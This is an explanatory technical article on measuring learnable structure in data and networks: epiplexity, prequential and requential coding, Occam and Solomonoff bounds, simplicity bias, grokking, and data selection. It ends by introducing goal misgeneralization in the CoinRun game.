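For the smaller dataset, the total in the table is shortest after two blocks of training, which gives an epiplexity of 2 million bits. For the larger dataset, it is shortest after all five blocks, which gives 4.7 million bits. With a computing budget of only three blocks, the estimate for the larger dataset would be 3 million bits.

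Loss curves often follow a power law. If the loss after D tokens is E + (D₀/D)^β, where E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, the area above the final loss is about

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

Finzi and colleagues use a β of 0.285 for language. With unlimited computing, doubling a dataset would then increase its estimated epiplexity by about 64% and nearly double its time-bounded entropy.

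The prequential estimate isn't a rigorous bound. It is the difference between two code lengths, each at least as long as the shortest possible description, so it can be too high or too low. If a better method could use the final network to encode the data in 14 million bits, subtracting 15 million would remove too much. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, a theorem stating that the shortest description of the network and data together is about as long as the shortest description of the network plus the shortest description of the data given the network. The theorem guarantees that a short program for the network exists, but not that it runs within the time limit.

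### Transmitting only what the student lacks

In the example, 15 of the 19.7 million transmitted bits were noise. Requential coding avoids most of this cost. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set out the method, which uses two networks. The teacher trains on real data, and the student is the network whose length they want to measure. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. A shared random seed allows the receiver to generate the same list.
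2. The sender chooses a candidate with a rule that favors batches more probable under the teacher than under the student. The rule makes the chosen batch equivalent to a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. The sender and receiver each train their copy of the student on that batch, and the sender trains the teacher on more real data.

If Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, the average cost of a step is close to the divergence

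KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log₂ Q(batch)/P(batch)],

where E_Q is an average over batches from the teacher. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the divergence by at most 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, which is negligible for large batches. If the teacher and student agree exactly, almost any candidate will do, and the message takes only a few bits even if the data are very unpredictable.

The student's description length is the total number of bits needed to encode its training batches, which is roughly the area between the teacher's and student's loss curves on real data. If the student's loss is 0.01 bits per token higher than the teacher's, a batch of 500,000 tokens takes about 5,000 bits to encode. Prequential coding would need 1.5 million bits for a batch of the same size at 3 bits per token.

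The receiver can rebuild the student without the teacher, in about the time of an ordinary training run. This gives the student an explicit code with a known running time, which the prequential estimate doesn't provide. But a valid code for one network bounds only the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, and a program with a slightly shorter total could divide it very differently between the two.

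Measuring the code length takes much less computation than producing the code, because the experimenter can draw each batch directly from the teacher and record the divergence instead of searching through candidates. According to Qiu and colleagues, this takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. Training the student and the teacher accounts for 2 of the 2.33, and sampling from the teacher accounts for the rest. Finzi and colleagues had earlier found this approach 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method.

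Producing the code would require searching about 2^KL candidates per step, or about 10³⁰ for even a 100-bit step. Dividing the batches into smaller pieces makes the search easier but adds a few bits per piece. Requential coding is therefore a way to measure networks rather than a practical way to send them.

In tests on text and images, Qiu and colleagues compressed networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. Requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. It also gave lower values than the prequential estimate with the noise subtracted. Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate is typically several times the requential one. The two still rank datasets similarly, especially datasets of the same kind, but they warn that this agreement isn't guaranteed.

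### What the estimates depend on

Both estimates leave out everything that the sender and receiver share in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) lists the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and its settings. For labeled data, it also lists the unlabeled inputs. Neither estimate counts knowledge in the initial weights, so a network that has already learned English would give a lower estimate for English text than an untrained one.

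Poor tuning can make data appear to have more structure. If the losses in the five-block example were 6, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3, the final loss would be the same, but the prequential estimate would rise from 4.7 to 6.5 million bits. Looking for the shortest total code guards against this, but only if someone has tried the better settings. The estimate also depends on the details of the method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) trains a network from scratch at the start of each block, instead of continuing a single training run, and uses blocks of exponentially increasing length.

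The requential estimate also depends on the teacher. Qiu and colleagues shorten the code by averaging the teacher's weights over recent training steps. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it to its earlier loss. Neither change affects the data, so part of the original estimate must have come from the method. The code length also never decreases during training, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier.

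Finzi and colleagues believe that errors from the choice of architecture and settings are usually too small to change the ranking of datasets with clearly different epiplexities. That is plausible when the same kind of network suits all the datasets. The cellular automata give a reason for caution, because a program outside the chosen family would have removed most of the measured differences.

Both methods are also awkward to use during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could directly guide weight updates. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces two estimates that replace the final loss with the current training loss, so that a system can choose data during training without knowing the final loss.

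Qiu and colleagues trained networks with up to a billion weights and compared their code lengths at the same loss. Unexpectedly, the larger networks had shorter codes, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Part of the reason is that a larger network uses more computation on every token, both when the sender encodes it and when the receiver rebuilds it. Qiu and colleagues think the smaller networks' codes might also get shorter if more computation were spent on them, for example by using larger networks to encode their training data.

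## Does a shorter description mean better generalization?

The code lengths in the previous section describe networks and their training data. A short code is useful for prediction only if it is informative about inputs the network hasn't seen. When those inputs come from the same source as the training data, a simple theorem relates code length to the network's performance on them.

### The Occam bound

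Suppose that training examples are independent random draws from some distribution, and that an unknown rule labels each one 0 or 1. A learner has a list H of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and picks one that labels every training example correctly. Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical study of this setting in 1984. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents its central result. If the number of examples m satisfies

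m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε on new draws from the same distribution.

To prove this, take a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm). The condition on m makes this bound at most δ.

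There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses of 1,000 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner needs (693 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. Doubling the length of the hypotheses roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

A small change lets us compare hypotheses of different lengths. Before seeing the data, choose a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and give each hypothesis h a share 2^(−L(h)) of the allowed failure probability, where L(h) is its length in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples then has an error rate of at most

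(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

After 70,000 examples, this limit is about 1% for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits and 0.1% for one of 100 bits. Li and Vitányi sum up the idea in *Two Decades of Applied Kolmogorov Complexity* (1988): "if one can find a shorter representation of data, then one learns."

L(h) counts every bit of the hypothesis, whether that bit describes a pattern or an accident, so the bound depends on the hypothesis's total length rather than on its sophistication. For example, a table that stores 70,000 patternless labels takes about 70,000 bits, and the bound limits its error to 69%, which is worse than guessing.

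Noisy labels make the guarantee much weaker, because no short hypothesis fits them perfectly. The standard version for this case limits the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new draws to

√((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For a 1,000-bit hypothesis and 70,000 examples, the generalization gap is at most 7 percentage points. Lowering this bound to one point takes about 3.5 million examples.

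A rule with a long description can still generalize well. Aaronson considers rules that label a number 1 if it lies between two endpoints and 0 otherwise. Endpoints with a million digits take millions of bits to state, but a learner can find a good approximation from a few hundred examples. No such rule can label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, which limits the rules' ability to fit accidental patterns in the data. Their VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, is 2. A more general theorem uses the VC dimension in place of the description length.

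The bound also holds for any code chosen in advance, however strange, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy rather than a belief about nature. They recommend simple models for small samples, even if a very complex process generated the data.

### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's theory of prediction doesn't require independent examples. His predictor, M, considers every program that could be printing the sequence seen so far. It gives a program of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote. Suppose the true sequence x₁x₂x₃… has a shortest program of K bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound

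Σₜ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) ≤ K ln 2,

where M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is the probability that M gives to the correct next bit.

The true program alone contributes 2⁻ᴷ to the probability that M gives to the whole sequence. That probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, so the sum of −ln M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is at most −ln p, the bound follows.

For a 1,000-bit program, the total error over an infinite sequence is at most 693. Each wrong prediction adds at least ½ to that total, so there can be at most about 1,400 wrong predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states this limit as about 1.4 wrong predictions per bit of the program. If the source is random, a similar bound applies to the expected total of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. This bound depends on the complexity of the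 source, not on the randomness of its output.

The bound holds even if the pattern in the sequence changes partway through, as long as one short program prints the whole sequence. But it limits only the total error, and the errors can come at any time. Suppose M predicts where the cheese is in a series of mazes. After 10,000 mazes with the cheese in the corner, M may still be wrong about the first maze where the cheese is somewhere else. It can adapt only because it is then given the right answer. A network that has finished training usually gets no such correction.

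No computer can run M, because some of the programs it includes may never print another bit. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity is "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning". Efficient learning also depends on how hard it is to find a short description.

### Short rules that are infeasible to learn

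The pseudorandom functions in the previous section have short descriptions and are quick to compute. If the key has 1,000 bits and each output is one bit, the Occam bound implies that any key that fits about 70,000 examples very probably predicts at least 99% of new outputs. That many examples are therefore enough in principle, but no efficient algorithm can learn to predict those outputs.

By definition, no efficient test can tell a pseudorandom function's outputs from coin tosses, so no efficient learner can predict them noticeably better than chance on new inputs. If one could, we could identify an unknown source by giving the learner examples from it and counting its correct predictions on new inputs. It would get about half right for coin tosses and more for the pseudorandom function.

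More natural problems can be just as hard. According to Aaronson, Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that any efficient method for inferring the rules of a regular language from random examples of correct and incorrect sentences would also break widely used cryptosystems such as RSA. Goldberg and colleagues write that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

They also survey results in which a fast and reliable test that only distinguishes structured objects from random ones is enough to build a learner. In those settings, any cryptography that rules out the learner also rules out the test.

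The choice of training examples can also affect whether a short rule is learnable. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, alters each function in a hard-to-learn family so that its outputs on a few special inputs reveal its key. With a 1,000-bit key and 1,000-bit inputs, the change affects 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. A learner that trains on uniformly random inputs will almost certainly never see one, so it still fails. A learner that trains only on the special inputs needs about 7,500 random draws to see them all, after which it can read the key and predict the function everywhere. So if one-way functions exist, training on the test distribution is sometimes worse than training on a different one. Pérez-Guijarro proves that this can't happen for a uniform test distribution if all examples are about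 equally informative.

### Beyond the training distribution

The Occam bound requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback of the theory, because scientists also want to predict phenomena unlike any they have observed.

Suppose one hypothesis always sends the simulated mouse to the corner and another always sends it to the cheese. If both take 1,000 bits to describe and the cheese was in the corner in all 70,000 training mazes, both error rates have the same upper limit of 1%. The hypotheses disagree in every maze where the cheese is somewhere else. The limits are still correct, since they apply only to mazes like those in training.

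A 30-bit difference in length helps very little, since it raises the longer hypothesis's limit only from 1% to 1.03%. In Nelson Goodman's famous riddle of 1955, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green before 2030 and blue afterwards" fit the same observations. The second is longer in English, but it would be shorter in a language that had the word "grue" for that combination and no word for green. Aaronson argues that the choice of vocabulary matters less as learning problems grow, because translation usually lengthens a description only by a constant or a constant factor. That is true of the number of examples a learner needs, but even a small constant can change which of two particular hypotheses is shorter.

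A weaker guarantee holds if training includes a few of the new inputs. If no input is more than c times as probable in the test as in training, the error rate can rise by a factor of at most c. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 5% of the training mazes and the test uses only mazes of that kind, c is 20. A hypothesis with a 1% error rate in training is then wrong in at most 20% of the test mazes. If training had no such mazes, no finite c exists, so there is no guarantee.

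Li and Vitányi showed in 1991 that one training distribution gives a finite c for every computable test distribution. This universal distribution, m, gives each string x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). For a computable distribution P, a two-part code with P as the model shows that K(x) is at most about K(P) + log₂ 1/P(x), and rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ c · m(x), with c about 2^K(P).

Li and Vitányi call a distribution simple if it satisfies an inequality of this form for some c. Therefore, if a learner can reach any desired accuracy on examples from m, it can also reach any desired accuracy on any simple test distribution.

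The guarantee can require a huge number of examples. If the test distribution takes 20 bits to describe, c is about a million, and achieving 1% error under that distribution with a 1,000-bit hypothesis could take 70 billion examples from m. Drawing those examples is also impractical, because it would mean running random programs that may never halt. The result does show that a guarantee can extend to new distributions, but the training data have to give some weight to everything that might come up later. Simple examples are frequent under m, which can also make learning easier. For instance, an efficient algorithm can learn very simple finite automata from such examples, although learning finite automata in general is hard.

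### Simplicity bias in networks

The Occam bound is usually useless when applied to the raw weights of a large network, because describing the weights takes far more bits than there are training examples. But the function the network computes may have a much shorter description. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training method to find functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data.

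Even before training, networks tend to compute functions with short descriptions. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which function of 7 input bits each network computed. Functions whose list of 128 outputs compresses well appeared far more often than others.

To see whether the bias improves generalization, Mingard and colleagues trained networks of the same kind on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks predicted most of the missing answers when the target function was simple, and their accuracy fell toward chance as the target became more complex. Starting from weights with a much larger spread weakened the bias in some networks. These networks still fit the training data but did worse on simple targets.

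The strength of the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a function chosen at random from all those that fit 64 answers would almost always be complex. To offset this, the probability of each function must fall roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary networks have a bias about this strong. Their measure estimates a function's total description length, not its structure. The measure predicted accuracy on held-out inputs, but these came from the same small set as the training inputs.

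The simplicity bias can also hurt generalization. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered the bias by changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its combined input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. They instead defined the function by about 50 adjustable points and searched for the shape that gave the best results on held-out data, training a new network for each shape they tried.

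For image classification, the search for new activation functions gained little. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant that is already popular. But when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7.0 for a handwritten seven, new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Teney and colleagues also tested 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across datasets.

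Teney and colleagues measured complexity as total variation, which is how much the output moves up and down along straight lines between training inputs. This tracks neither structure nor description length. For example, the last digit of a whole number follows a very short rule but jumps constantly, while a gently sloping curve may need many bits to specify exactly. Their experiments therefore show that a preference for smooth functions can hurt, but not that a preference for short descriptions would. Total variation also didn't fully predict accuracy, since on one image dataset, networks with different activation functions had the same total variation but different accuracy.

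### Compression during grokking

The complexity of a network can change a lot during training. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic with some entries left out. One network learned nearly all the training entries within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to get the missing entries right. The researchers called this delayed generalization grokking.

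The Occam bound may explain why a late solution can generalize when an early one doesn't. The addition table for arithmetic modulo 97 has 9,409 entries, and each answer takes about 6.6 bits. Storing half of the answers takes about 31,000 bits, which is far too many for the bound to guarantee anything with 4,700 examples. If the network's solution could be compressed to 2,000 bits, the bound would limit its error rate to about 30%.

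Branton DeMoss and colleagues tracked this kind of compression in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). At each stage of training, they looked for a coarser version of the weights that kept the loss within a fixed tolerance and measured its compressed length. That length rose while the network memorized the training entries and fell as it began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization, a penalty that favors simpler weights, stayed complex and didn't generalize.

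This measure is an upper bound on the description length of an approximate copy of the network. It doesn't separate structure from memorized detail, and at its peak the description consists largely of stored answers. After complexity falls, the measure is also a loose upper bound on the structure in the table, since the rule explains every entry and leaves no noise. The fall accompanied better accuracy on missing entries of the same table, so the experiments test generalization within the training distribution.

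Teney and colleagues found that new activation functions can eliminate the delay in grokking, and that networks using them learn functions with higher total variation. These findings are compatible with the results of DeMoss and colleagues. Addition modulo 97 follows a short rule, but its value drops from 96 to 0 each time the sum reaches a multiple of 97. A network that favors smooth functions may therefore be slow to learn the rule.

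### The local learning coefficient

Another way to measure a network's complexity is by how precisely its weights must be specified. Some fraction of the weight settings near a solution have a loss within a small amount a of the solution's loss. As a shrinks, this fraction falls roughly as a^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within a of the minimum form an interval with a width proportional to a^(1/2), so λ is ½. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is only ¼. A model with d independent parameters typically has a λ of d/2, but a network with many redundant weights can have a much smaller one.

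The connection to MDL comes from the number of examples. With n examples, differences in average loss much smaller than 1/n hardly matter, so the code only has to pick out a setting within about 1/n of the best loss. Such settings make up a fraction of about n^(−λ), and it takes about λ log₂ n bits to specify one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the corresponding formula from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models with redundant parameters. Up to smaller terms, the code length for n examples based on the settings near a solution u is

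n ℓ(u) + λ(u) ln n,

where ℓ(u) is the average loss on the examples and natural logarithms replace logarithms to base 2. As in MDL, the two terms are the costs of the data and the model.

The local learning coefficient therefore tracks the length of the model part of the two-part code, which is a closer measure of structure than the total length. But it describes the solution the network has reached, including anything memorized, so it equals the amount of structure in the data only if that solution gives the best two-part code. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tested the Pythia family of language models and found that estimates of the coefficient correlated closely with how far the networks could be compressed.

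The formula also predicts when a simple solution should be preferred to a more accurate but complex one. Suppose the simple solution's λ is 10 lower and its loss is 0.001 higher. Its code is shorter as long as 0.001n is less than 10 ln n, which holds up to about 117,000 examples. Beyond that, the complex solution has the shorter code. Strictly, this applies to Bayesian inference, which averages over all settings of the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the settings that Bayesian inference favors, but they consider the theory a useful guide to how networks develop.

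Liam Carroll and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). Each training input contained several points generated by a linear rule from a fixed set, and the network had to predict the next value. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first learned a general method that works for any linear rule. They later replaced it with a specialized method that identifies which of the training rules is in use. As the theory predicts, the specialized method had a lower training loss and a higher local learning coefficient. It was also worse on rules outside the training set, so longer training harmed out-of-distribution generalization.

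In that experiment, the simpler solution carried over to new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which designers want the more complex solution but training produces a simpler substitute.

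## Does data with more learnable structure give better transfer to new tasks?

For a given dataset, the Occam bound favors the shortest model that fits. When choosing the dataset, however, Finzi and colleagues propose training on data whose best model is long. They hypothesize that parts of a trained network may work on data unlike the data that produced them. For example, an induction head is a circuit in language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow. It works on English, computer code or a list of invented names. If data with more epiplexity put more structure into the weights, a network trained on them should have more to reuse.

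Two datasets can give the same final loss but differ in how much learnable structure they contain. A network can have a loss of one bit per token on coin tosses, from which it learns nothing, or on English text, from which it learns a lot. Epiplexity measures the amount of learnable structure regardless of its content, so high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to a particular task.

### The same chess games in two orders

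Finzi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on chess games from Lichess. They wrote out each game in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying them in order, whereas predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game could have reached it.

The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so the networks predicted it less well but learned more from it. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, probably because the networks then learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

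Next, they took a network with 10 million weights from each version and trained it further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. One task was to find the best moves in hard chess puzzles, rated above 2000. The other was to sort positions into nine classes by how far ahead one side was, according to the chess program Stockfish. The two networks did equally well on the puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging positions. Finzi and colleagues think it had developed a richer representation of the board.

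The format of the tasks may also have affected the results. Each example in the position task starts with a board, as the board-first games do. In the moves-first games the board comes last, so the network trained on them never had to use a complete board to predict anything. The puzzles start with moves, which should have helped the moves-first network, yet it only tied with the board-first one. With just two datasets, the experiment can't separate the effect of more structure from the effect of structure about boards.

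### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images. A token was one character of text or chess notation, or one pixel. They used requential coding, networks with up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Epiplexity was a tiny share of the total information in all three datasets.

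The estimates for larger datasets rely on published scaling laws and the area under the loss curve. With unlimited computing, the paper's formula and constants give an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of language, about 3% of the total information. For a trillion raw pixels from 32 × 32 images, they give about 5 billion bits, less than 0.2% of the total. The image estimate rises to about 14 billion bits if another network first converts the images into discrete codes that capture larger features, so it depends heavily on what counts as a token.

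These rankings might help explain why training on text helps with tasks as far from text as controlling robots and forecasting time series, while training on images usually has narrower benefits. But the comparison didn't measure transfer. By the same reasoning, chess records should prepare a network for a wider range of tasks than images do, which Finzi and colleagues didn't test.

### Choosing training data by epiplexity

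In August 2026, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues published a more direct test in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate language model with 124 million weights on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The five parts were web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, scientific preprints and computer code. They estimated each part's epiplexity from the loss curve and tested the models zero-shot (without further training) on seven sets of questions.

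Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy, while the size of the trained model's weights had a correlation of only 0.01. With five data points, the p-value for the epiplexity correlation is 0.05, and Su and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". Ranking the five points by epiplexity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that two neighbors are swapped. Of the 120 possible orders, five agree at least this closely, so a random order would do as well about 4% of the time.

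Even if the correlation is real, it may arise because some training data resembles the tests more than other data does. Web pages had the highest epiplexity and accuracy, and preprints and code had the lowest. The tests mostly cover everyday reasoning and reading in ordinary English, which web pages resemble much more than code does. Programming tests might have reversed the accuracy ranking without any change in epiplexity.

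Su and colleagues then built a method, EpiSelect, that chooses the mix of training text as training proceeds. Suppose a model has trained on n tokens of one kind of text, and one more token would lower its loss by d. The area above the final loss then grows by about n × d, because the lower final loss applies to all n earlier tokens. If the loss L follows a power law with exponent α and can never fall below E, this gain is

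α(L − E).

EpiSelect therefore favors text on which the model still has a lot to learn. It also estimates how much training on one kind of text lowers the loss on others, although these effects were mostly small.

Su and colleagues compared EpiSelect with sampling in proportion to the amount of each kind of text, and with Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an earlier method that favors text on which the loss is falling quickly. Finzi and colleagues had found that ADO raised both epiplexity and accuracy on the Pile. But Su and colleagues found that training on the Pile's web pages alone beat ADO, which makes the Pile a poor dataset for comparing selection methods, so they switched to the Common Pile, which has 30 kinds of text. The table gives average percent accuracy on ten zero-shot tests, with standard deviations over three training runs.

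| Method | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

For the smaller model, EpiSelect's lead over ADO is well within the variation between runs. For the larger model, the half-point lead exceeds that variation, and EpiSelect had the best or tied for the best score on nine of the ten tests. However, these models hardly beat guessing on some of the tests. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, the best score was 53.2%.

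It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from epiplexity. Suppose α is 0.3 for two kinds of text, and the loss could still fall by 1 for the first and by 0.2 for the second. Their gains are 0.3 and 0.06. EpiSelect samples each kind in proportion to e raised to its gain, so it would choose the first only about 1.27 times as often as the second. If these numbers are typical, EpiSelect samples all 30 kinds roughly equally. Su and colleagues didn't compare it with equal sampling, so greater variety alone might account for some of the improvement.

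### Generating data to learn from

Su and colleagues also trained a model to write high-epiplexity text. They started with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy, the generator, wrote batches of text, and the other, the learner, trained on them. After each batch, the generator received a reward equal to the drop in the learner's loss on a sample of the text generated so far, including the new batch.

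Two simpler rewards failed in opposite ways. Rewarding predictable text made the generator repeat itself. In its output, 47% of four-token sequences repeated an earlier part of the same sample, compared with 3% in real text. Rewarding the generator on the newest batch alone pushed its output toward noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems, as expected of a measure that gives low scores to repetition and noise.

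The benefit for the learner was less clear. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the original GPT-2 averaged 73.9 ± 1.6 points and the learner 76.7 ± 0.3. But a learner trained on text from an unmodified GPT-2 reached 76.0 ± 0.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. About 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain came from judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task on which the original model's score varied by 9.5 points between runs. The learner also became worse at predicting real text. When both models started from random weights, the method gave no improvement.

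### A counterexample with a different measure

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to show that a score for structure can rank datasets in the wrong order. Each sequence has a long background section followed by two symbols and an answer. The answer indicates whether the two symbols belong to the same hidden group in the informative sequences and is random in the others.

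Li trained a small transformer on each of two datasets. Dataset A has a highly regular background, but only 10% of its sequences are informative. Dataset B's background is less regular, and 95% of its sequences are informative. Li then froze each transformer and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from its internal state. The final test changed the background patterns but kept the rule for the answers.

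| Training run | Lead of A on the structure score | Lead of B in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | −0.6 points |
| 2 | 1.24 | 24.9 points |
| 3 | 1.22 | 47.4 points |

The score ranked A first every time, but B gave better accuracy in two of the three runs. When Li made the answers equally informative in both datasets, A kept its lead on the score and the average difference in accuracy fell to 0.6 points. A's lead disappeared when Li instead made the backgrounds equally regular, so the lead came from the backgrounds.

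However, Li's score mainly measures how little noise remains, not epiplexity. Apart from a negligible term for the number of weights, it is the best validation loss with its sign reversed. A dataset of only zeros would get the best possible score, although its epiplexity is almost zero. For the chess games, the score would be higher for the moves-first version, which had the lower loss but also the lower epiplexity.

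The area above the final loss might be larger for either A or B, and Li doesn't report it. A's lower final loss makes its area larger, but a very regular background might also be quick to learn, which would make the area smaller. The models also trained on the same 50,000 sequences 12 times, whereas the prequential estimate assumes that each batch is new.

Some of B's advantage in accuracy may come from better labels for the classifier rather than from what the transformer learned. The classifier learned from the answers in each dataset, and only about 5,000 of these were informative in A, compared with about 47,500 in B. Li's experiment shows that low loss on one dataset doesn't imply good transfer, but it doesn't show whether epiplexity would also have been misleading.

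### Spread-out information can be useless

Another counterexample concerns a fast approximation to epiplexity, which Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin introduced in July 2026. *Compositional Objectives* uses it to train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network with fixed random weights, the observer, also processes the image. A linear formula then predicts the encoder's numbers from the observer's. The score is

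½ Σⱼ log₂(1 + η sⱼ²),

where η is a constant and the singular values sⱼ measure how strongly the formula acts along each independent direction. Training adjusts the encoder to raise this score.

For a given total of the sⱼ², the score is highest when they are all equal. If η is 1 and the total is 8, the score is about 1.6 bits with a single direction and 4 bits with eight equal directions. The score is therefore higher when information is spread across many directions, whatever that information is.

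*Compositional Objectives* gives an example where this fails. The input is three independent random signs, t, a and b, and the task is to report t. One encoder outputs t and a, and another outputs a and b. If the observer sees all three signs, both encoders get the same score, but the first allows perfect answers and the second allows only guessing. The example also applies to epiplexity itself, since a program that copies two of the three signs has about the same length whichever two it copies.

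If the observer sees only t and a, the encoder that outputs t scores higher. But whoever removes b from the observer's input has to know that the task doesn't need it, because the useless encoder would score higher if the observer saw only a and b.

In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a more even spread also did not always come with better performance. Showing the observer partly masked images instead of whole ones made the spread much more even and raised classification accuracy from 3.2% to 7.0%. But the encoder with the more even spread was no better at recognizing textures or answering questions about the relations between objects. These results come from only two training runs per method, and the switch to masked images also changed how the images were prepared.

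### Total structure and task-relevant structure

Li distinguishes between the total structure a network can learn from a dataset and the task-relevant structure, which is the part that helps with a particular family of tasks. Suppose a network learns 1,000 bits about chess and 5,000 about birdsong from one dataset, and 3,000 about chess and 1,000 about birdsong from another. The first dataset has more total structure, 6,000 bits against 4,000, but the second is probably better preparation for chess.

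A score that depends only on the data ranks two datasets in the same order for every task. If the first dataset is better for birdsong and the second for chess, that ranking is wrong for one of the two tasks. Estimating total structure more accurately cannot fix this problem, which affects epiplexity, its approximations and any other measure that does not depend on the task.

Such a score can still predict average performance over many tasks if most of those tasks need the structure that dominates the data. That may be true of web text and general language tests, which would explain the modest gains from EpiSelect. But we can't confirm it from the data's epiplexity, because it is an assumption about the tasks.

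Measuring task-relevant structure requires examples of the task. One such measure, described by Finzi and colleagues, is surplus description length, which William Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is the sum of a network's losses while learning the new task, minus the losses that would remain even with good performance. A smaller value means the network has less left to learn, so the reduction relative to an untrained network measures, in bits, how much earlier training helped. For the simulated mouse, this would require mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. More intricate walls could raise the epiplexity of the training mazes, but they wouldn't help the mouse learn to follow the cheese.

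## Can description length tell which goal a system has learned?

When two goals fit the training data equally well, a natural guess is that a network will learn the one with the shorter description. The simple video game CoinRun is a good test of this guess because researchers know exactly which goals fit its training levels equally well.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In the 2022 version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

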